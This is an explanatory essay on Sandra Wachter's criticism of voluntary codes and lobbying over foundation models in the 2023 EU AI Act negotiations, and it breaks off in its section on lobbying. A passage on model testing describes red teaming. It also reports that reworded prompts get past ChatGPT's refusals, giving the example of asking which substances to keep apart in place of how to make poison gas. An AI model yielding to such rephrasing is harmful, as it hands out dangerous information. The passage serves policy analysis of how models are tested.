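# Sandra Wachter on foundation models and lobbying in the 2023 EU AI Act negotiations

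## The 2023 negotiations and the record of Wachter's remarks

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its main terms in December 2023. In the final weeks before the agreement, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with voluntary codes. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that other companies use as the base for many applications. Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to the attempt and to the lobbying she thought had probably produced it.

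### A law about uses

The Commission's draft had 85 articles and nine annexes. In *Der AI Act*, the Linz law professor Rainer Palmstorfer classes it as product safety law, like the rules for toys and lifts. Under such law, a manufacturer has to make sure that a product is safe for its purpose before putting it on the market. The Commission applied this idea to AI and sorted systems by what people use them for.

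The draft proposed to ban a few uses as an unacceptable risk. AIhub's *European parliament approves draft EU AI act* (2023) gives "real-time" biometric identification as an example. High-risk systems were those for use in areas listed in the law, such as hiring and policing. Their developers would have to manage risks, check their data, document the system and make human oversight possible. For chatbots and a few similar systems, the draft required only that people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else counted as minimal risk and carried no new duties. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* notes that this category covers most uses of AI. For example, the developer of a program that grades texts for clarity would have no new duties if customers used it on old press releases, but would have all the high-risk duties if it were sold for screening job applications.

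All this depends on somebody being able to say what a system is for.

### How foundation models entered the draft

The Commission's draft had no provision for foundation models, which have no single purpose. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe how such provisions were added. The Council, which represents the member states' governments and has a presidency that rotates every six months, acted first. Under Slovenia's presidency the draft gained an Article 52a, which left general-purpose AI outside the Act until somebody sold or used it for an application that the Act covered. The French presidency then proposed certain duties for any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use, and the Czech presidency wanted such systems to meet all the high-risk duties. France had therefore chaired the drafting of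 some of the first binding rules before it argued against such rules in November 2023, although a presidency is supposed to broker a common text and set aside its national position.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. Within weeks, a technical question for specialists became a public one. At a hearing in the German parliament the following May, the Amsterdam law professor Natali Helberger called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application ever and said its website had received 1.8 billion visits in April, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023). Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* that generative AI had forced lawmakers "to scramble to modernize" the bill.

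Parliament went furthest. On 11 May 2023, two of its committees agreed a text with new duties for providers of foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) describes these duties as perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Kohn and van Neerven add that Parliament's new Article 28b brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time, and that its duties applied whatever the risk category. This departed from the original design, because a developer would now have obligations for what it had built before anyone had decided how to use it. Opponents later complained that such rules endangered the risk-based approach. They were right that the design had changed, but that does not settle whether the change was a mistake.

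In a compromise text of 19 November 2023, the Commission also replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which Kohn and van Neerven take to mean the same thing. The adopted law kept the new term, though Wachter, like most people in the 2023 debate, generally said "foundation model".

### The trilogue

An EU law such as the AI Act needs the consent of both Parliament and the Council. When the two want different texts, their negotiators meet representatives of the Commission in a trilogue. Parliament sends its rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file. The country holding the Council presidency, which was Spain in the second half of 2023, speaks for all the governments. The Commission, which wrote the original proposal, suggests compromises. Negotiators settle the disputed points in political meetings, and officials work on the wording in technical meetings before and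 after. Any deal then goes back to Parliament and the Council for a formal vote.

Spain could not simply overrule the three governments. Under the Council's voting rules, four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy together have well over 40 per cent, so they needed one more country to block the Act.

The meetings take place behind closed doors. Corporate Europe Observatory calls them "secretive" in *Byte by byte* (2023). The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has an interest in saying this, but nobody disputes that the meetings are closed. This matters for judging what outside experts said at the time, because academics and journalists followed the talks through leaked drafts and press reports.

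The main dates are these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council presents its position, a date given in a parliamentary paper of the Bundesregierung, Germany's federal government.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The trilogue is due to start the same night, the law firm Freshfields reports in *AI Act* (2023).
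- 24 October 2023: the fifth trilogue meeting.
- 9 or 10 November 2023: talks over foundation models break down.
- 6 December 2023: the final round begins.
- 8 December 2023: the negotiators reach a deal just before midnight, as Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* records.

In an interview before the October meeting, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's rapporteurs, had already named foundation models as one of three remaining stumbling blocks, along with governance and the Council's wish for law-enforcement exemptions from the bans (Fleming-Jones, 2023, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). According to Kohn and van Neerven, an agreement seemed within reach at the meeting on a tiered approach with stricter duties for the most powerful models, and on 5 November the Spanish presidency circulated a draft along those lines.

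Accounts of the breakdown differ by a day. Kohn and van Neerven place it on 9 November, at a meeting of a Council working group on telecommunications, where objections arose to any regulation of foundation models and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the session two hours early. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates a deadlock in the trilogue to 10 November. Later that month, Euractiv (2023) reported that the three governments wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules. By the end of November, the models had become what Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, called "a sticking point" for the whole Act.

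The negotiators were also under time pressure. Belgium was to take over the presidency in January, Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for an agreement at around February. The last round of talks took more than 36 hours over three days, according to the digital rights network EDRi in *EU AI Act* (2023).

### Wachter's background

Wachter is a lawyer who studies how people can get explanations of automated decisions that affect them, and how the law can catch discrimination by software. In 2017 she, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the EU's data protection regulation contains no binding right to have an automated decision explained. She then proposed a workable substitute with Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, the counterfactual explanation, which tells a rejected loan applicant what would have had to be different for the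 bank to approve the loan. The three later argued that developers cannot reduce the legal test for discrimination to a formula, because European courts rely too heavily on context when they apply it. The news service Table.Media, in *Sandra Wachter* (2025), calls her the co-founder of explainable AI, although the field has many founders. It also credits her with helping to shape the AI Act, so she was a participant in the debate as well as an observer.

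### What the record consists of

The fullest source for Wachter's criticism is Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), the transcript of an online press briefing on 7 December 2023. The Center is a non-profit that gives journalists quick access to scientists. Its editor Bastian Zimmermann questioned Wachter and Philipp Hacker, professor of law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder. Many of the questions came from journalists in the chat.

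The Center had planned for Wachter and Hacker to discuss the result of the trilogue, but the negotiators, who had started the day before, were still negotiating. The EU had postponed its press conference several times. The media were reporting a compromise on foundation models, and Hacker guessed that it followed a Spanish proposal of 28 November, but neither he nor Wachter had seen the text.

Some of Wachter's statements concern positions that were already known, such as Parliament's June amendments or the three governments' call for self-regulation, and readers can check these against the positions themselves. On the compromise she could only express hopes and fears, so a final law that differs from what she feared does not show that she misread it. She called her main points a "wish list" (translated from the German) and added that time would tell whether it was realistic.

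Zimmermann asked whether sensible rules could come out of sixteen-hour sittings. Wachter said she understood the pressure, because a delay into the election period might stop the law from passing at all. But she added that settling matters in January would be no drama and that a proper set of rules was worth the wait.

The panel was narrower than the Center had planned because Jan Peters of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who was to speak for AI research, had fallen ill. Hacker opposed the three governments' position as firmly as Wachter did, although he partly explained their motives. No developer or government official was there to answer her, so the briefing is good evidence of her views but shows little about how well her arguments stood up to challenge.

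Science Media Center Germany edited the transcript, using square brackets to mark words the editors added to repair or replace what a speaker said. Most of these edits fix grammar, but a few affect the meaning. When Wachter discusses red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden output, she calls it "certainly [no] 'silver bullet'" (translated). The editors added the "no", and they are surely right, since she goes straight on to explain the method's limits. Elsewhere, part of a sentence is missing because the sound failed. The Center also published a video recording, which German speakers can use to check the doubtful passages. Wachter spoke German with some English terms, so every English quotation from the briefing is a translation.

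A second substantial record comes from an earlier public hearing on generative AI, which the Bundestag's digital affairs committee held on 24 May 2023. Wachter appeared by video. The Social Democrats had proposed her, according to the Bundestag's list of invited experts, *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023). She spoke about liability along the chain from developer to user, transparency about training data, the labelling of AI-generated content and the values that go into the design of a system. Six of the eight invited experts submitted written statements that the committee printed with the record. Wachter did not, so her spoken remarks are the only record of her contribution. They are also in German, so any English version is a translation.

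The hearing fills some of the gaps in the briefing. It took place three weeks before Parliament's vote and before the November revolt, so what Wachter said there about responsibility cannot be a reaction to the revolt. She also faced people who disagreed with her. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, argued for as little regulation as possible, and Rasmus Rothe, chairman of the German AI association, asked for more self-certification. Hacker also attended and told the committee that he had advised the European Parliament on the Act.

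Even together, the two transcripts provide limited evidence of Wachter's views. She spoke for about eighteen of the briefing's 53 minutes, including two minutes directly answering the question about the three governments and the lobbying. In Berlin she gave a five-minute opening statement and took one short round of questions. Her remarks on both occasions were spoken, without footnotes, and neither occasion was in the weeks between the November breakdown and the final round, when the dispute was most intense. She may well have given other interviews in 2023 that would add to this record.

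Wachter's best-known work on the subject came later. The Berkman Klein Center's *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) presents her essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. In it, she argues that lobbying by big technology companies weakened the Act, and she proposes remedies. She published the essay after the final text had become public, so it is not evidence of what she said, or could have known, in December 2023.

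## Who should answer for the risks of a foundation model

A company that licenses out a foundation model usually can't know everything its customers will build with it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest legal duties should therefore fall on the customers. Wachter thought the model maker should have duties too.

### The industry's case

In September 2022, about two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on the paper for TIME magazine, which had obtained Commission documents through freedom of information requests and published the paper in full. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, but it conceded that people could put the model's capabilities to high-risk uses.

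OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment that would have made a generative system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. It thought labelling the output and telling users they were dealing with a machine would be enough. It wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment. It also wanted exceptions in education and employment, which the Commission had listed as high-risk areas, so that a model could draft job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to choose from, without facing the strictest duties. OpenAI described its own precautions at length and seemed to suggest that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, who read the paper for TIME, took this to mean "trust us to self-regulate".

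OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 left out both the amendment and the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It instead gave providers of foundation models a shorter list of duties, and OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category. Lawmakers also added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision, which Leufer thought met OpenAI's wishes very well.

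None of this proves that the paper caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same changes. Corporate Europe Observatory records that in March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent its paper, Parliament's two rapporteurs still wanted to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities with no risk at all. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its overview and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. The text was also not final, since it was only Parliament's position for the trilogue.

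Perrigo had reported in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (2023) that Google stated the principle more generally in a document for the commissioners' offices in the summer of 2022. Google called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and argued that they were not themselves high-risk because they have no specific intended purpose. An industry letter that Microsoft co-signed the same year added that providers could not "exhaustively guess and anticipate" what others would build on their software.

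Arthur Mensch, the head of the French model developer Mistral AI, said "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" in a statement that Willison (2023) posted on his blog that November. He compared foundation models with the programming language C, arguing that people can use C to write malware, but governments ban the malware rather than regulate the language.

Some people with no model to sell also argued this way. Ulrike Luxburg, who works on the theory of machine learning at the University of Tübingen, compared AI techniques with the Windows operating system, which a scientist and a terrorist can both use. She made the comparison at an earlier press briefing, a week before Parliament's June vote, where Wachter was also on the panel. The transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Regulierung von KI*, is in German, like the December one.

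### Clay and spring water

Wachter did not mention OpenAI's lobbying at either press briefing. The June briefing and her Bundestag appearance in May both took place before TIME published its findings on 20 June, and in December she named no company as a lobbyist. She came closest in June, when she asked whether Europe should want companies that refuse to come if they have to follow ethical rules. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that the company could "cease operating" in the EU, as Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (2023). She may have been thinking of Altman, but she didn't say so, and TIME's findings can't be attributed to her.

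She did answer the argument that OpenAI and Google had made. Taken together, her remarks in June and December amount to this:

1. Three parties affect what harm an AI system does: the maker of the foundation model, the company that builds an application on it, and the user.
2. Those who have influence should also bear liability.
3. Some things have to be right whatever the use. A supplier of clay must make sure that it is not poisonous, because the supplier knows that people will make vases and ashtrays from it.
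4. A fault in the model passes to every application, so the model maker should correct it at the source.
5. If a technology has so many uses that nobody can foresee the risks, it is high-risk by definition.

Wachter concluded that all three parties must answer for their part. The potter is responsible for the vase or the ashtray, which she considered ethically quite different because a vase holds flowers and an ashtray encourages smoking. The buyer can keep pens or coins in the vase, but is liable for hitting somebody with it.

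In December Wachter also compared a foundation model to a mountain spring that contains lead and supplies a village's homes. She said it would make little sense to force every household to install a filter while nobody kept the lead out of the spring. She still wanted checks on the applications, which are the filters in this comparison.

Her emphasis had changed since the June briefing, where she complained that the draft dealt mainly with the supplier of the clay and largely left out the potter and the buyer. This is an odd description of a draft that put most of its high-risk duties on whoever developed the finished system. It fits chatbots outside the high-risk areas better, because their developers had few duties. She never argued that the model maker alone should be responsible.

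The German word Wachter used, *Haftung*, normally means liability for damage. The AI Act mostly sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong. Two other EU laws still in preparation, on product liability and AI liability, were to deal with compensation. The Innsbruck law professor Matthias Kettemann explained in June that the AI liability law would presume that the AI had caused the error unless the company proved otherwise. In December Wachter regretted that the media paid these laws so little attention.

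### Testing the premises

Luxburg accepted that developers can influence a lot in training, but she said that nobody can really predict what a model will produce or write software guaranteed never to produce anything unwanted. She thought that if somebody uses a language model to spread fake news in an election, that person is responsible. Wachter could agree, since she doesn't blame the clay supplier for the blow to the head. They disagree about how much the supplier can be expected to guarantee.

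The comparison between a foundation model and poisoned clay fits some risks better than others. It fits well for outputs that are unacceptable in any application, such as images of child abuse or working instructions for a bomb. Many other risks depend on how the model is used, just as lead in clay matters more in a cup than in a doorstop. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment. Similarly, a model that associates nursing with women may do little harm in a poem but a lot in a recruitment tool. The clay comparison therefore supports some basic duties for every model maker, but not the full set of high-risk duties.

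The case for fixing faults at the source depends on who can fix them. Supporters of regulation told Perrigo that only a model's developers know how they trained it and can change it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, accepts in its November 2023 paper *Protect the EU AI Act* that application developers can reduce factual mistakes. But it argues that biased training data will lead to more discriminatory output whatever they do. This claim and Wachter's claim that a fault affects every application are both too strong, because a company can filter out some faults, and others don't matter for its product. Wachter needs only the weaker claim that many applications inherit the same faults and that their developers often cannot repair them. Hacker argued in December that it makes no sense to correct an error a thousand times in the applications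 if somebody could correct it once in the foundation model.

The comparisons with C and Windows also fail here. Wachter said in June that if a spreadsheet discriminates against job applicants, somebody must be liable, however simple the software. On its own, this example supports Mensch's position, because nobody would blame the maker of the spreadsheet program for formulas that an employer had typed in. But a foundation model comes with associations it has learned from data that its developer chose. Customers get these associations without asking for them and often cannot see them.

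Wachter's claim that unforeseeable uses make a technology high-risk by definition is the weakest part of her argument. A risk is high when serious harm is likely enough, or the possible harm bad enough, to worry about. Having many unknown uses only makes the risk hard to estimate. Paper and electricity also have countless uses, and that alone doesn't make them high-risk. She also wasn't using the Act's definition, which classes a system as high-risk based on its intended area of use. She needs to add that some likely uses could do serious harm, and OpenAI had conceded something close to this about GPT-3.

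Google made the reverse mistake when it inferred that its systems were not high-risk because they had no specific purpose. Not knowing the uses doesn't make them safe either. The uses also weren't very hard to foresee, since OpenAI itself had mentioned job descriptions and exam questions in 2022. A developer can anticipate that employers and schools will be among its customers, even if it cannot list every application. Parliament asked providers only for "reasonably foreseeable risks", according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and did not automatically class their models as high-risk. That seems a better response to uncertainty than either Google's conclusion or Wachter's.

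### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a company licenses a language model and builds a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The model has learned from its training data to associate career breaks with unreliability. As a result, women who have taken parental leave score eight points lower than equally qualified men. An employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, so a woman whose application deserves a 75 scores 67 and doesn't get an interview.

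Under the industry's approach, the tool is high-risk because it is for hiring, and the company that built it has to find the problem. If careful testing reveals it, the company can remove dates from the applications, adjust the scores or switch to another model, but it cannot examine the training data or retrain the model. The model maker owes the company only what their contract provides. The Council's text would have let developers of general-purpose AI give up responsibility with a standard disclaimer, a loophole that the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, wanted negotiators to keep out of the final Act. Another company that uses the same model to rank employees for promotion has to discover the bias for itself.

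Under Wachter's approach, the model maker would have to look for such associations before selling the model and reduce them where it could. Customers would also need to know which ones remain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) recommends that regulators require this kind of information to be passed along the supply chain. The company that built the tool would still have to test it, because a general check for bias could easily miss career breaks, which matter only when someone scores applications. The employer would answer for rejecting people on a score alone.

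This is the fairer division, because no company has to answer alone for a fault it cannot repair. But the rejected applicant may not know whom to sue. When a journalist asked in June who would be liable if a medical AI made a wrong diagnosis, Wachter said it would probably depend on the case and that several parties might share the liability. A court would have to ask how free the doctor was to overrule the AI and what the software's maker had done against bias, which often leads to wrong diagnoses for women and people who aren't white. She thought liability would probably be a matter for insurers in the end.

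### How to check a model

These duties would achieve little unless somebody could check whether model makers had met them. Companies favoured red teaming, which Wachter thought useful but not enough. Outside testers can usually only send a model questions and read its answers. She compared them to people who want to know whether a house contains anything dangerous but may only talk to the doorman. They can ask him how to build a bomb, or try to get trade secrets or personal data out of him, and if he tells them, they have found a problem. But they never see the rooms, so in her view they cannot test systematically. She added that the industry has its reasons for promoting red teaming so strongly.

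In March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials and told them that it could make the system refuse requests about dangerous substances. Perrigo noted that researchers had shown that the right prompts could get around such refusals. Kettemann gave an example in June, saying that ChatGPT would not explain how to make poison gas but would answer someone who asked which two substances to keep apart for health reasons.

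However, Wachter was too pessimistic about what outside testers can learn. In the hiring example, they could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in a career break and measure the gap in scores. They would not learn what caused the gap or whether the developer had known about it.

Wachter wanted broader audits in addition to red teaming. In December, Hacker suggested borrowing from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 40 of that law gives vetted independent researchers access to very large platforms, and he had long campaigned for a similar right in the AI Act. Wachter agreed at once and said that lawmakers could quickly adapt the existing rules. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft asked lawmakers during the trilogue to remove references to independent experts from the duties for foundation models.

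Access to a model would not make it easy to understand. Luxburg said that no inspector could read the full code of such a system and confirm that it was all correct, and she knew of no German authority with the expertise or staff to try. Hacker said that a senior OpenAI representative had admitted to him in conversation to not fully understanding the models either. Hacker wanted more public money for research into better tests.

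Hacker also wanted researchers to be able to experiment on the model itself, not just ask it questions, but he warned that this could expose trade secrets. A researcher secretly working for China, for example, might request access and copy the model. He said that the law must prevent this and that safe access would not be easy to arrange, though he thought much was still possible. One way might be to let researchers work only on the developer's own computers, under supervision. They could then examine the model without taking a copy, but they would depend on the company they were checking.

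## Voluntary codes or binding rules for foundation models

Wachter wanted duties for model makers and audits to check on them. Both require a law that can compel unwilling companies. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a short discussion paper that would have left foundation models without such a law, at least initially.

### The November paper

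Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) supports the AI Act as a whole, but for foundation models it proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow principles agreed by the G7 countries. The mandatory part is a model card for every foundation model, in which the developer explains how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments suggest the card might include the model's size and intended use, the results of any studies of bias, and the red teaming done to test its security.

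A governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would be able to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. Nobody would face sanctions at first. After an observation period, the governments would consider sanctions only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting the breaches, and only after an impact assessment.

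Press reports differed on how voluntary the proposed rules were. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which relies on Reuters, describes voluntary rules that would bind the companies that signed up to them. The paper itself requires a model card from every developer. Under either version, a developer that published nothing would at first have faced no penalty.

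The alternative was binding rules in two tiers. According to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, the Spanish presidency's mid-November compromise imposed basic transparency and documentation duties on all foundation models and reserved some stricter duties for those used on a large scale. Verfassungsblog adds that developers of "high-impact" models would have had to accept red teaming before release and outside audits afterwards. The three governments rejected the two tiers in one sentence and gave no reason.

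On 19 November, the Commission offered them a compromise text that kept two tiers but added only a non-binding code for the most powerful models, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Two officials who attended a meeting on the text two days later expected it to be the starting point for further talks.

Parliament was angry. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quotes one of its officials as saying, "This is a declaration of war." Axel Voss, who had earlier resisted classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, also rejected the paper. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, quotes his argument that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament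 was already asking for.

### The case for codes

The governments' first reason was that the Act should regulate applications, because the risks lie there rather than in the technology itself. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, thought this was necessary "to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

They also wanted Europe to have AI companies of its own. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, worried that very large companies could comply with the Act but smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha would struggle. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much," TIME quotes him as saying. To that end, President Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and the German government had promised in August to raise its AI research funding to nearly €1 billion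 over two years.

Their third reason was that the rules were "un-tested". This was a fair objection, because nobody had yet written the technical standards that would specify how much testing by a developer was enough. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo in favour of strict binding rules, concedes this.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, defended the proposal better than the governments did. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a statement of 23 November, it objected that the tiers would depend on a model's size, which does not measure its risk. It also said that the EU's data protection regulation still caused legal uncertainty after five years. In *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), published the day before the final talks, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, denied that mandatory self-regulation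 meant having no rules. Companies, researchers and civil society would write standards together. These could be quite specific, and they could be revised as the technology changed, whereas fixed rules in the Act would soon be out of date.

This is a good argument for letting somebody other than the legislature write the details, but it isn't an argument against penalties. A law can leave the technical details to a code that experts update every year and still fine companies that ignore their duties. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the adopted Act has both a code of practice and fines for breaking the law.

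The DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, took a different position from Bitkom. It wanted a moderate approach that would neither overregulate developers nor release them from all responsibility, and it said the G7 code should not replace important transparency requirements.

### Lex imperfecta

At the December briefing, a journalist asked why the three governments had taken this position, and Zimmermann asked Wachter what she thought of it. Her answer is her only known press comment on the subject. TIME, ITPro, Meyer and Davies covered the dispute in November without quoting her.

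Wachter was "very, very disappointed", because she had thought the question was settled for good. She said foundation models could violate the fundamental rights of the hundreds of millions of people who live in Europe, for instance through discrimination. She also mentioned misinformation and damage to the environment. Given these risks, she called the idea of self-regulation "actually almost outrageous" (both quotations translated from the German in Science Media Center Germany's transcript).

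Wachter argued that self-regulation lets companies choose whether to follow the rules. Lawyers call a rule that nobody can enforce a *lex imperfecta*, an imperfect law. Obeying such a rule is a burden and breaking it carries no penalty, so the only incentive it creates, she said, is to break it. In her view, relying on a company's ethical feelings was not enough, and the law had to punish non-compliance.

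She did not mention that the three governments had left room for sanctions later. This makes their proposal only slightly better than she suggested. A developer could have ignored the code throughout the observation period, and even repeated breaches would have led only to a study of whether to have penalties. The EU would then probably have needed new legislation to introduce them, and the AI Act had already taken more than two and a half years. The paper also mentions sanctions only for breaches of the transparency requirements, so a company that published an honest model card for a dangerous model would not have faced any.

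But Wachter's claim about incentives is too strong. Companies sometimes keep unenforceable promises because breaking them would drive away customers, damage their reputation or lead to a stricter law.

Customers could have pushed developers to follow parts of the code. A company that builds a hiring tool needs to know how the underlying model behaves, so it has a reason to buy from a developer that publishes a proper model card. But this works only if the company has a choice of suppliers and some bargaining power, and Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, observes that model makers can often dictate contract terms. Job applicants rejected by the tool lack even this influence, because they are not the developer's customers.

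Reputational pressure works only if outsiders can see a breach. Outsiders would easily notice a missing model card, and the plan to publish suspected violations would have added to the embarrassment. They would be much less likely to notice if a developer had tested for bias carelessly or left out an awkward result. Stanford CRFM had some evidence of how well reputational pressure works by itself. Its researchers had rated developers on what they disclosed about their models and found "pervasive opacity", with signs that transparency was getting worse.

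### Twitter and the disinformation code

The threat of a stricter law did not stop Twitter from leaving the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation for online platforms in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Hacker raised this case at the start of the briefing. He said that anyone who no longer feels like regulating themselves simply leaves, and the authorities cannot hold them to the rules. Wachter used the example again in her answer about the three governments.

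Twitter is a good example because it faced an unusually credible threat. It left even though the Digital Services Act was already law and the Act's duties for very large platforms would apply from August. A foundation model developer in 2024 would have faced only the possibility of a sanction system at some unknown date.

However, Google, Meta and other large platforms stayed in the code, so the example shows that codes fail with the company that cares least about them, not that they never influence anybody. For foundation models, that failure may be the more important point, since one careless developer can supply thousands of applications. Verfassungsblog makes the broader claim that the big platforms took responsibility for hate speech only once they were regulated.

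### Seat belts and compliance costs

Wachter answered the economic objection by comparing the AI Act to road safety rules. She said everyone would think it mad for a manufacturer to offer to sell cars in Europe only if they needed no seat belts or airbags and their drivers needed no licences and could ignore speed limits. In her view, the Act's rules were meant to protect people and human rights, not to hold back research or profit.

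The comparison explains why a risky product needs rules even if they cost money, but it is less helpful for choosing those rules. Engineers can measure what a seat belt does by crashing a car with and without one, whereas in 2023 nobody could say with much confidence which tests would make a foundation model safe. Still, manufacturers sold cars for decades before governments required seat belts, and many people died in the meantime.

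It also leaves open how much the rules would cost. Hacker answered this with The Future Society's memo, which had just come out. Its researchers estimated what a developer would spend to comply with Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest version on the table. They started with a model that takes 10^24 floating-point operations to train, which was close to the frontier at the time, and put the total investment at about €60.7 million. The cost of compliance had these parts:

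| Item | Cost | Share of total investment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation: five extra staff for three months | €362,500 | 0.59% |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | 0.16% |
| Technical documentation and quality management | €360,000 | 0.59% |

These costs total about €824,000. The memo puts the share at 1.34 per cent, which Hacker rounded to one per cent. For a model a hundred times larger, the share fell to 0.07 per cent. Hacker called the price entirely justified, saying that anyone who wants to play in the Champions League has to follow its rules and can't ask for ten substitutions.

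The researchers made some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a model that fails its first outside evaluation. But €41.4 million of the total is a year's staff costs, which they estimated from OpenAI's accounts and applied to models of every size. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says that Mistral had 22 employees. Without any staff costs, compliance would still be only about 4 per cent of the remaining total. The share would rise further for a company that rented its chips, because the memo's estimates are based on developers buying them.

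Hacker also went beyond the estimate when he said that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford the rules. The memo lists six companies with models in the 10^24 class, but not these two. Parliament's duties applied to foundation models of any size, and the researchers treated the €360,000 for documentation and quality management as a fixed cost. For a €5 million model, this item alone would equal 7 per cent of the model's cost. Habeck's worry about smaller companies was therefore a reasonable objection to Parliament's text.

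However, this was a weak objection to the two tiers. Stanford CRFM judged that most of the disclosures it proposed for the lower tier would have "minimal cost", because developers already had the information. A few, such as describing the sources of the training data, would cost more. The researchers left out lawyers' fees and admitted that their pricing was informal. But the three governments wanted much of the same information in their model cards, so a small developer would have gained little from their plan. The plan would mainly have benefited companies with models in the upper tier, which were mostly American in 2023.

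Hacker thought the governments had made another miscalculation. Germany and France each had a couple of promising model makers, but far more European companies built on other companies' models or used different kinds of AI. In his view, letting model makers regulate themselves would shift the burden onto all these other companies. Stanford CRFM notes that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, did ask for requirements on foundation models.

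Wachter agreed with the governments that Europe should have models of its own. The big developers were in America and China, and every application built on their models made Europe more dependent on them. Returning to her comparison with a spring, she said that if the source disappears, nobody at home has anything to drink. She proposed public funding for universities as well as industry. She doubted that Europe could keep up with Meta but thought it could at least create an alternative. Hacker noted that Aleph Alpha had just raised 500 million, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI.

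### Lobbying in autumn 2023

Wachter said that "very strong lobbying strategies" were "probably" behind the governments' late change of course (translated). She offered no evidence and named no company. Her claim was an inference, apparently from the timing. Others were less cautious. Verfassungsblog had stated two days earlier that the governments acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

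There was a great deal of lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the technology sector's annual budget for lobbying the EU on all subjects, not just AI, grew from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. Vranken, in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, reports the organisation's counts of meetings about AI in 2023 up to late November. Companies and their associations accounted for 66 per cent of the meetings held by members of the European Parliament, up from 56 per cent in 2019–22, and for 86 per cent of those held by senior Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory later put the Commission figure for the whole of 2023 at 78 per cent.

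These percentages have little bearing on Wachter's claim, because Parliament and the Commission were not the ones who had changed their minds, and nobody counted the meetings of all three governments. The evidence about individual companies is more relevant.

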